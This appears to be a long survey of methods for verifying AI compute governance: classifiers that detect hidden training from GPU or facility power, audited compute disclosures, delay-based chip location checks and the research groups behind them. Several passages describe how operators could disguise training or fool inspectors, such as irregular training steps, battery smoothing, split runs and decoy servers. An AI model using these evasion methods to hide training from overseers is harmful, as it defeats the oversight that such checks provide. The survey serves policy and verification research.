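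A typical classifier works like this:

1. Software or a probe records signals such as power, temperature and memory use.
2. The overseer cuts the recording into short windows, for example of 30 seconds.
3. A program reduces each window to a few dozen numbers, such as the average power and how regularly it repeats.
4. A learning algorithm studies windows whose true workload is known. The usual choice is a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees that each ask a series of questions about the numbers and then vote.
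5. The researchers test the classifier on runs it has never seen. They must keep all windows from one run together, or the classifier could score well by recognising the run.
6. The overseer chooses how much suspicion should trigger an alarm. An inspector hunting for secret training would accept more false alarms than a cloud company that doesn't want to bother its customers.

### The experiments so far

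Few experiments have tried to identify training across a whole data centre. Earlier researchers had distinguished AI work from other computing when nobody was hiding anything. The main tests against a cheating operator all date from 2026, and none used measurements from a full-size AI data centre.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and Tajdari at the University of Virginia. They recorded 1,404 runs of AI, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200. Their classifier correctly identified whether a window of readings contained training 98.2% of the time, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows without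 training. At that rate, about 3,000 of 100,000 chips serving customers would be flagged at any moment, so an overseer would have to combine many windows before acting.

Over five rounds, the researchers then invented disguises for training and retrained the classifier on them. The classifier always detected disguises it had been retrained on. Against disguises it had not been trained on, it detected at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, but only 43–87% of the disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier's inner workings. A real overseer can retrain only on the disguises it knows about, so the lower range better indicates how the method would perform against a state.

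Rahman and Tajdari expect energy use to be the hardest thing to fake, because training on a given amount of text takes three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it. That helps only if the overseer knows how much text the chips processed. The readings also pass through software that the machine's owner could alter. Cloud customers don't control that software, so the method already suits cloud providers. Chips operated by their owner would first need the protected reporting channels that on-chip metering also requires.

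To avoid trusting the chip's own readings, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. (They work at Pivotal Research and Intelligence Security Laboratories, which are not universities.) They made 930 five-second recordings, at ten million readings a second, while the chip ran 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the weights, probably because it spends much of that step waiting for memory and so draws less power.

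Four disguises slowed training by 28–69%. The classifier still detected at least 99% of the training under three of them, even when its training data did not include the disguise used. It detected only 48–88% under the fourth, which hid small weight updates among ordinary inference. An extra rule that detects the dip in power raised that to at least 98%, though Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this disguise. These results have not been tested on other kinds of chip.

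An international agreement is unlikely to allow a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, therefore tried to detect training with one meter on the electricity supply to a whole facility. Kimpson is at the University of Melbourne and Baker at Oxford, and Graham took part through MATS, a research training programme. Their method looks for the once-a-second rhythm, which wanders because one slow or overheated chip holds up all the others. They borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a faint tone as its pitch changes:

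$$V = \frac{1}{n}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_n}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n} L_j(k_j) - \sum_{j=2}^{n}\lvert k_j - k_{j-1}\rvert\right]$$

The software divides a five-minute recording into $n$ = 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. $L_j(k)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far the power fluctuation at frequency $k$ stands out from the typical level in frame $j$. The software then finds the path through the frames with the highest total $L_j(k)$, after subtracting one point for each 1/16 hertz that the path moves between frames. Training produces a strong tone, so a path that follows the tone scores highly even if its frequency drifts. During inference, no slowly moving path stays above the noise for long. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of 0.91, which gives a 1% false alarm rate.

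In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency caught 98% when the frequency was steady but only 23% when it varied by 0.4 hertz. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, detection fell to about a third.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways to hide training. Only making the amount of work per training step very irregular helped much, and the strongest version of this hid up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a day, the meter still detected 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Irregular steps also make training less efficient. In a test with a 30-million-parameter model, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same loss. The extra compute is a real deterrent, but at the sixfold yearly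 gain in algorithmic efficiency estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a developer would offset it in four to five months.

The electricity data came from a model of a data centre, and the researchers constructed the inference part themselves. An operator could install enough batteries to smooth out the rhythm, though the Verifier could then place its meter between the batteries and the chips. Compute thresholds pose a further difficulty, because the rhythm shows that some training is going on but not how large the run is. A facility that may legally train small models would therefore set off the alarm too.

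A month later, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different method, which needs no examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the Verifier records what that work looks like and treats anything else as suspicious. After 23.4 hours of measurements on a GPU, the method flagged at least 99.9% of windows of forbidden training, including training under five disguises. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

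At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The monitor also depends on the first recording. Leaving out a legitimate activity causes constant alarms, which makes the mistake obvious, but if the operator secretly trains during the recording, the monitor treats training as normal and raises no alarm for it afterwards.

### Divided runs and reinforcement learning

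A developer can divide a training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a modest customer. At 35% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million H100-hours. If the developer split it equally among ten providers, each would see 800,000 H100-hours, too few for a run of that size. To detect the run, each provider would have to recognise its share as training, and the providers would have to pool customer records, perhaps across borders, so that somebody could add up the shares.

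Training spread over several sites is harder still to identify, because the sites may not share a cloud company. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately assumes that decentralised training will work almost as well as training in one place. If so, ten sites with 500 H100s each could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in about 67 days, and each would need only around 0.6 megawatts. Chips within each site would probably still work in step, so a power meter might detect the rhythm, but only if inspectors knew the site existed. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart's MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), favours tracking chips over searching for secret buildings.

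At known sites, inspectors could also require the operator to explain all traffic into and out of each cluster, and tap a random selection of the optical fibres to check the explanation.

Reinforcement learning is harder for classifiers to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of its time writing attempts at tasks, which is the same computation as answering a customer. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so a developer that trains on one in ten of the tokens it generates spends 77% of the compute on inference. The developer could even generate the tokens on separate chips. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp recorded reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figures are little evidence of how well classifiers would detect it. To detect it, an overseer has to know where the model's output goes, which electricity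 readings won't show.

### Combining several kinds of check

Any one of these methods can fail, so proposals for international agreements combine them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, sets out six layers. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices attached to them, such as network taps and power sensors. The other three rely on people, through measures such as whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. If three independent checks each missed 30% of violations, only 2.7% would get past all three. Probes on the chips and a meter on the building would not be independent, because both measure electrical power and one good way of smoothing it could defeat both. Many of the technologies in the paper still have to be built or tested against serious attack.

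Harack and colleagues estimated how far states could verify different kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or sharing chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
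| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They propose verifying rules on data centres by installing special-purpose hardware on site and building a jointly inspected data centre that would work much like Shavit's neutral cluster. Their estimate allows for fast algorithmic progress and for military users who want to keep their work secret. It also assumes the five years of effort, so it describes what a large programme could achieve and is not a forecast that states will undertake one.

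Scher and Thiergart survey similar methods but sort them by how much access a state would grant. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also have strong precedents. Most of the technical methods need years of research, but Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology.

Their method rules out a large run by accounting for all the chips' time. The operator declares what its chips did, and the Verifier confirms as much as it can, partly by re-running some of the declared work. Both then check whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and 2.8 million are enough for 10^25 FLOP at full speed, so the Verifier would have to account for about 96% of the time.

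In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that power readings could classify workloads when the adversary is a state, unless inspectors had temporary access to the code to learn what honest work looks like. Kimpson's method takes much the same approach without the code, by recording declared work. Its main weakness is that the recording could be dishonest, which access to the code could help to catch. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, also published by MIRI, describes another design that could start sooner. Network taps send data to an auditing environment, which recomputes part of the work and releases only a report in an agreed format. Neither side has to trust any of the other's digital components, because both cross-check the results and physically watch the equipment.

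### Audited reports of where compute goes

A regulator might learn more by having a company account for all its chips and paying an auditor to check the account. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) argues that almost any agreement to slow AI development needs such audited accounts. The auditor would have to confirm that the visible chips do what the company says and that the company has no hidden ones. Without the second check, a company could comply on the visible chips while breaking the rules on hidden ones.

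Dean and Larsen, Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, published a procedure a week later:

1. The company logs every job, with its user, chip type, chip-hours and other details. For inference, the log also states whether the output feeds into training, which is the information needed to catch reinforcement learning.
2. It converts different chips to a common unit, estimates how much compute sat idle, and uses AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs improved its models' capabilities. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities.
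3. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen jobs that it classed as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

The random sample is a safeguard that takes little work. If 10% of the compute in that class really went to capabilities, a sample of 30 jobs, drawn in proportion to compute, would include at least one capabilities job 96% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise that job from its description.

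The purpose is to let companies prove that they have moved compute away from capabilities research. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an invented company before and after such a shift:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
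| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remainder is customer traffic that the company also trains on. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year the point when AI research by AI systems accelerates out of control.

Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic procedure. They argue that further auditing measures could keep the error around 6% even under strong pressure. This is an estimate for an untested system, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. With an error of that size, auditors could distinguish a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities from one that spends 19%, but they could not enforce a compute threshold. If the 6% applies to all of a company's compute, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could hide 60,000 of them, enough at 35% utilisation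 to finish a 10^25 run in under six days and a 10^26 run in eight weeks.

False reports also need consequences. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. Anthropic has partly done this. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. A company that misleads investors in such a filing can face legal action, so these figures carry more weight than they would in a blog post, but they don't show how much of the research made the models more capable.

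## Checking where a chip is

An audit of a company's compute covers only the chips the auditor knows about. Buyers of smuggled chips won't report them, so enforcing export controls requires checking the chips themselves. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview in the newsletter of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain because such estimates are based on schemes that investigators and journalists have uncovered, and nobody knows what share of all smuggling those schemes account for.

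A chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, explains why diverted chips are hard to trace. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know that it intends to divert the chips. Foreign resellers are liable under US law, but US officials can rarely see their records without help from another government. BIS relies on tips, licence data, intelligence and visits abroad, which catch some smugglers.

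### Timing a signed reply

Most researchers who have compared the options favour delay-based location verification, also called ping-based. The Verifier runs "landmark" servers at known places, and a check has three steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip's registered public key.

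As with signed meter readings, this identifies the chip and rules out old replies. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal outruns light. If a signal travels at speed $v$ and the round trip takes time $t$, the distance $d$ satisfies

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if a message to a chip and its reply take 10 milliseconds for the round trip, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment holds messages in queues. A limit that holds whatever the signal travels through uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which gives 1,500 km.

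One server's timing can only place the chip within a circle. Suppose the first server's circle has a radius of 1,000 km, and a second server 1,500 km away gets its reply in 6 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 600 km of it. The chip must then be where the two circles overlap, a lens-shaped area 100 km across and about 540 km long. A third server would usually shrink this area further. If the circles didn't overlap, devices in two places would have to be answering with the same key, which would be evidence of cheating.

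An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer, because nobody can sign a random number before it arrives. Tokyo is about 1,760 km from Shanghai, so a chip in Shanghai needs at least 17.6 milliseconds to answer a Tokyo server over fibre, which is too slow to pass for a chip in Tokyo that answers in two.

A fast reply from a chip is strong evidence that it is near the server, while a slow one could mean that the chip is far away or the network is congested. An honest owner can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but a smuggler can be detected, if at all, only by failing to provide that proof.

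IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) describes a version in which the chip sends the first message, with the time written in it, and notes that whether the chip or the server goes first could affect security. If the server records both the start and end times, nobody has to trust the chip's clock.

### Accuracy on real networks

A chip can reply quickly only to a nearby server. IAPS used Japan and China as its case study, with measured internet delays, and simple arithmetic shows why server locations matter. Fukuoka, in southern Japan, is roughly 880 km from both Tokyo and Shanghai. If a chip in Fukuoka takes 18 milliseconds to answer a server in Tokyo, the reply shows only that the chip is within 1,800 km of Tokyo, which doesn't rule out Shanghai. If it answers a server in Fukuoka in 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 km of that server, which rules out all of China.

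According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmark servers are needed for good accuracy worldwide. Spread evenly over all land outside Antarctica, 500 servers would each cover a circle with a radius of about 300 km. Data centres cluster around cities and cheap power, so a Verifier could place the servers much closer than that to most chips.

IAPS puts the accuracy of delay-based methods at about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the network. Academic researchers have worked for years on locating internet computers by delay, and one study had a median error under 100 km. That is encouraging, but the study's estimates were best guesses, and half of them were off by more than the median. An export-control officer needs a limit that holds for every chip, including those whose owners want to mislead. Much of the expertise is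 in universities. An implementation outline with the same title as IAPS's paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors at Cornell, Tel Aviv, Carleton, Ruhr Bochum, New York University and Carnegie Mellon, though none of them wrote it.

CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fibre covers 20 miles (32 km) and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small equipment delays matter. Each extra millisecond spent signing the reply adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the Verifier, unless the Verifier knows how long signing takes and can subtract it.

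The method already works on existing hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, and AI Frontiers reports that a firmware update could add the function to chips already in use. This is a large advantage over on-chip meters, which need years of development. However, a demonstration with a cooperative owner shows only that the chip can respond, and is little evidence of how well the system would work against smugglers. Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence tool also infers location from network delay, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, but Voltgrid News reports that the signed statements the tool relies on work only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, which exclude the H100.

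### Other ways to locate a chip

Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing a reply, with errors of about 3 to 100 metres. But the chip would have to work out its own position and report it, and IAPS found that equipment costing about $200 can fake the satellite signals. The signals are also hard to receive in data centres. Methods that use phone masts, Wi-Fi routers or internet addresses have similar weaknesses, and most would need an antenna that AI chips don't have.

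Inventory software lists an owner's machines, but the owner presumably controls what it reports. Video checks take less labour than in-person visits. An inspector might watch recordings or live feeds, or direct somebody to walk through the building with a camera. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could stage the scene or use AI to generate the video. They also describe random return requests, in which the end user must send back a particular chip at short notice.

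An on-site inspection is the most direct check. In Shavit's proposal, inspectors would compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the records. BIS knows what exporters shipped but usually doesn't know what each site holds now. Only a special class of approved data centre has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

Inspectors can be deceived during a visit even when the records are good. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, conspirators filled a facility with non-working replica servers, carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors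 should check people's credentials against a list they received beforehand, test that the equipment works, and examine the labels for tampering.

Another approach checks whether machines are still together, not where they are. A source quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that constantly confirm one another's presence, so that anyone moving one of them would have to move the whole "neighborhood". This would reveal if a few chips disappeared from a large site, but not if a smuggler diverted a complete cluster.

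### Georgetown's assessment

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most comprehensive university study of these options. CSET is a policy research organisation within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. The report covers which methods work, what they would cost, what they would miss, and who should run them.

The authors judged each method by four criteria: verifiability (someone other than the owner can confirm the result), accuracy (the result is precise enough to use), security (the method withstands cheating) and repeatability (the regulator can check again later). Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four. The rest fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. The table shows these results beside Avellar and Grunewald's ratings of effectiveness.

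| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Meets CSET's four criteria | Rating by Avellar and Grunewald |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite positioning | Position to within 3–100 m | Cheap to fake, weak signal indoors | No | Not rated |
| Phone masts, Wi-Fi, internet address | Position to within 50–500 m | Relies on insecure networks | No | Not rated |
| Inventory software | What the owner's system lists | Security | No | Not rated |
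| Video checks | What the camera sees | Staged or synthetic video | No | Medium |
| Return by post | That the owner can produce the chip | Disputed | No | High |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building | Labour, cost, decoys | Yes | High |
| Delay-based checks | Position to within 10–1,000 km | Coarse, and needs many servers | Yes | High |

The two assessments agree on the top two methods but disagree about returning chips by post. A returned chip proves that the owner could get hold of it, but not where it was when the request arrived. Whether that is good enough depends mostly on how much notice the owner gets, since air freight from China takes only a few days. CSET's stricter view therefore seems safer, although a return request would still catch an owner that had sold the chips and couldn't get them back.

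To choose between inspections and delay-based checks, the authors simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any scenario.

The advantage of delay-based checks over inspections should grow as companies deploy more chips, because the cost of inspections grows with the number of sites while most of the cost of a server network is fixed. CSET reaches the same conclusion. Checking a million chips once a day means about 12 checks a second, which a few ordinary computers could handle. If exports doubled, the load would rise to 23 checks a second, while inspectors might need to make twice as many trips.

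The ten million scenarios all come from one model, so they are weaker evidence than they sound. They show that the ranking doesn't depend on any particular cost or smuggling rate within the ranges tested, but they can't show how smugglers would respond to the system. Feldgoise said that the added expense could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is unknowable.

CSET therefore recommends a central system of delay-based checks, with small numbers of physical inspections to follow up its leads. The checks can show that a chip isn't where it should be, but inspectors still have to visit the building, look for the chip and collect evidence.

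The central part of CSET's recommendation is to make one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be and checking that it is there, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each owner had to report on its own chips instead, the system would depend on smugglers' honesty. This arrangement would also fill the gap that Avellar and Grunewald found in the law, where the seller's responsibility mostly ends at resale. CSET prefers a third party certified by BIS to operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer, for example, earns money from the sales that the system might call into question.

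CSET would phase the system in. Companies would first choose any method that meets the four criteria, which would let industry test the options. BIS could then make the best method compulsory or keep letting companies choose.

The report is cautious about whether governments should check where chips are. It concludes that location checks would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that they also have significant shortcomings, which reduce their net value and have received too little attention. Judging by Voltgrid News's summary of the press coverage, the two most important are that delay-based checks can't reliably distinguish between nearby data centres and can't show who is using a chip. The summary adds that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

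A location check finds whatever holds the chip's private key, which may not be the chip itself, since someone with physical access might be able to extract a stored key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. In small tests, they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. Larger tests are needed to show whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age and remain distinct across hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

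### Why the cost estimates differ

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. This does not contradict CSET's description of costs as "non-trivial", because the two refer to different things.

IAPS's figure covers software on the chips and a set of servers, for the narrow aim of showing that chips are not in restricted countries. If it had to cover 500 servers for three years, it would come to about $670 per server per year, which could rent a small server but would leave nothing for staff. CSET's system also needs an operator, a record of where every chip should be, and people to investigate leads and make visits. Most of these costs would last as long as the controls do and grow with the number of chips the system flags.

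The Trump administration requested $450 million for all of BIS in fiscal year 2027. Even if IAPS's estimate were too low by a factor of ten, the system would cost about 2% of that request. Staff is probably the harder constraint, since Avellar and Grunewald say BIS is short of money and relies on outdated technology.

### Two papers from the same institute

The 2024 paper separates two problems. The first is finding any chip without knowing in advance where it might be, which still had several unsolved difficulties. The second is confirming that a chip is not in a restricted country. IAPS thought this check was worth adding to chips as soon as possible. It expected delay-based checks to deter most adversaries from trying to fake a location, and thought that adding a central chip registry would probably make large-scale faking impractical for most non-state adversaries.

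IAPS saw further uses for the data. A sudden change in a chip's usual delay may mean that the chip has moved, though a new internet connection at the data centre has the same effect. A regulator could also require chips to slow down or stop when nobody can verify their location, as some printer cartridges do outside their sales region. The check would then be an enforcement tool and face the same objections as licences. Otherwise, IAPS stresses, the system lets owners prove a claim and does not let anyone monitor them unilaterally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly recommended that chip designers add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China (CNAS, 2025).

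The 2026 paper is more practical and examines what BIS could put in place in about a year. Delay-based verification is now one of ten mechanisms, and the only non-invasive one of the three that the paper rates highly effective. Avellar and Grunewald would use it continuously as a first line of detection, add occasional video checks, and save on-site inspections for risky exports and unexplained results. Independent auditors accredited by BIS could do much of the work, although no such accreditation exists yet. The paper requires a mechanism only to make evasion more expensive, not impossible.

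They also identify a limitation that the 2024 paper's more optimistic language obscured. The method reveals little about chips that are in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone switches them on. A reseller may divert chips at that stage, and the chips then never reply from their intended address. The system works on these chips only if somebody treats a missing reply as a warning.

A chip can also be silent because it is in storage, under repair or on an isolated network. Suppose a regulator tracks a million chips, of which smugglers have taken 20,000, and all of those are silent. If 3% of the rest are silent for innocent reasons, that adds 29,400, and only about 40% of the silent chips are smuggled. Smuggled chips tend to disappear by the shipment, so looking at groups makes the signal much clearer. A customer whose 2,000 chips are all silent is a better lead than 2,000 scattered silent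 chips. According to the 2024 paper, regulators would monitor chips in groups for similar purposes, sorting them by buyer or shipping company.

### The right place and the wrong user

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location reveals little by itself. A chip in a Singapore server might be serving a US company's regional customers, or it might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. It also argues that real-time tracking at scale is infeasible because it would require vast infrastructure and international cooperation. CSET's analysis is good evidence against the second claim, at least for periodic checks that time a chip's reply. The first objection still holds, and CSET makes the same point about chips that customers rent remotely.

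Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass every location check, so Avellar and Grunewald cover the buyer and the use with separate checks. Before a sale, exporters would search corporate filings and similar records for hidden owners, which helps to stop shell companies but doesn't cover what happens afterwards. Exporters could also compare a customer's stated purpose with its line of business, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as only slightly effective. The most relevant option for rented chips is an audit of how much computing capacity a cloud provider supplies to each customer, which they rate as moderately effective. Finding the Chinese company would depend on what the provider knows about its customers and is willing, or obliged, to tell an auditor.

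## How universities paired hardware and policy expertise

Designing a location check for AI chips requires knowing how a chip signs a message and what an export-control officer may demand of a reseller. Universities teach these subjects in different departments, so most groups that studied chip verification had to find people from outside their own field. How they found these people influenced much of the research they produced.

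The table lists eleven of the main university works. A "software prototype" is a method the researchers ran on real models, and a "concept" is a design or analysis on paper.

| Work | Universities | Main fields | Main outside partners | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jia and colleagues (2021) | Toronto, Wisconsin–Madison | Machine learning, security | Vector Institute | Software prototype |
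| Shavit (2023) | Harvard | Computer science | – | Concept |
| Choi and colleagues (2023) | Toronto, Harvard | Machine learning | – | Software prototype |
| Srivastava and colleagues (2024) | Stanford | Machine learning, cryptography | – | Software prototype |
| O'Gara and colleagues (2025) | Oxford, Oregon State and five others | Hardware security, AI governance | RAND, Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute | Concept |
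| Kumar and Manning (2025) | Edinburgh | AI governance | GovAI | Measurement (forecast) |
| Harack and colleagues (2025) | Oxford and others | Politics, arms control, AI policy | IAPS, MIRI, CNAS and others | Concept |
| Schnabl and colleagues (2025) | Cambridge | Computer security | – | Software prototype |
| Wan and colleagues (2025) | Berkeley, Stanford, Princeton, MIT | Computer science | – | Measurement |
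| Kimpson and colleagues (2026) | Melbourne, Oxford | Signal analysis | MATS | Measurement (simulated) |
| CSET (2026) | Georgetown | Policy analysis | – | Concept, with a cost model |

All four prototypes are software, and none of the teams that built them partnered with a policy organisation. Teams that included policy researchers mostly produced designs, forecasts and simulations.

### A computer scientist writing for governments

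Yonadav Shavit was the sole author of the 2023 proposal for chip logs and inspections. According to a MATS profile, Shavit worked at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, before writing a computer-science thesis on how to verify national-security claims about large-scale AI training.

Shavit, the paper's sole author, thanks twenty people for advice, including Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist known for work on privacy, and Helen Toner, then at CSET. At least five of the twenty, including Lennart Heim and Miles Brundage, also co-wrote the compute-governance survey led by Sastry, which Shavit describes as concurrent work.

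The advantage of a single author was that the same person chose both the political problem and the mathematics. A 2007 cryptography paper by Aumann and Lindell describes a "covert adversary", a party that will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. Shavit borrowed this assumption for the Prover, and it makes random sampling of chips sufficient.

In 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, writing for CNAS, divided adversaries into minimal, covert and overt ones. Longview Philanthropy used these categories to set priorities for its 2025 funding call. It reasoned that ordinary companies can be checked without special hardware and that openly hostile states will probably defeat such hardware, so it should fund protection against covert cheats.

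Unusually for a computer scientist, Shavit also ended the paper with the politics, setting out what the public, chipmakers, AI companies and governments would each gain.

Shavit, a doctoral student, could not build the system alone, and presented the paper as a high-level design with a set of open problems that, if solved, would be sufficient to make it work. Shavit then worked with Choi and Duvenaud at Toronto on one of those problems, verifying that training transcripts are authentic, and within the year they had tested methods on GPT-2. This collaboration is probably the clearest success of this kind of pairing, because Shavit knew what a regulator needed and helped write the tests.

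Shavit then joined OpenAI and, according to the MATS profile, moved from technical policy research there to the national security policy team. Shavit led the company's engagement with the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes and helped write its updated Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Shavit brought OpenAI a detailed understanding of verification. But the academic field lost the researcher who had designed its most complete inspection scheme to one of the companies that inspectors would visit.

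### The August 2024 workshop

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, brought together specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy in August 2024. O'Gara and colleagues wrote the resulting paper, and their biographies fall into two groups.

Four of the ten authors worked in AI governance. Aidan O'Gara was a doctoral student at Oxford, and Will Hodgkins was program director at the Center for AI Safety. James Petrie was the compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Gabriel Kulp worked in both hardware and policy, as a doctoral student at Oregon State and a fellow at RAND. O'Gara, Kulp and Hodgkins shared first authorship.

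The other six held university posts in hardware or its security:

- Vincent Immler, Oregon State
- Aydin Aysu, North Carolina State
- Kanad Basu, Texas at Dallas
- Shivam Bhasin, Nanyang
- Stjepan Picek, Radboud
- Ankur Srivastava, Maryland (not the Srivastava who led the Stanford work on repeatable training)

Several of the researchers had already worked on closely related problems. In 2019 Bhasin, Picek and two colleagues showed how to work out a neural network's design from the electromagnetic signals of the chip running it. In 2018 Immler had led the design of a tamper-resistant envelope that needs no battery. The 2025 paper recommends the same idea, in which the chip derives its secret key from electrical measurements of its own case. Opening the case changes the measurements, so the key is lost.

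For each of four mechanisms, O'Gara and colleagues covered earlier work, technical details, possible attacks and open questions, in that order. The hardware specialists' influence is easiest to see in the discussion of attacks. The team then examined what each of eight components needed by the mechanisms must withstand. For a counter that can't run backwards, for instance, they suggested burning a tiny fuse at each step. This suits rare events, such as activating a licence, but wouldn't work for counting arithmetic operations, which happen far too fast.

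The policy authors, in turn, narrowed the engineers' task. The paper raises the argument that monitoring makes sense only where the potential harm is too great for any later penalty to be enough, and that ordinary penalties could deal with lesser harms. This would limit monitoring further than the paper's proposal to monitor only the most powerful chips, and would leave engineers with less hardware to protect.

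The workshop produced a research agenda and no experiments. That was reasonable for participants who mostly came from different fields, but it left the building work to others.

### The policy centres at Oxford and Georgetown

Oxford's AI Governance Initiative mainly brought in expertise through co-authors. Harack and colleagues' report on verifying international agreements has 27 authors with 24 affiliations. Ten of them listed the Initiative as an affiliation, and five of those also listed another. The other 17 came from universities including Stanford, Harvard, Columbia and Southampton, from think tanks, and from two bodies with long experience of arms control, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Four of the 27 had also co-written *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 31-author survey of technical problems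 that engineers would need to solve.

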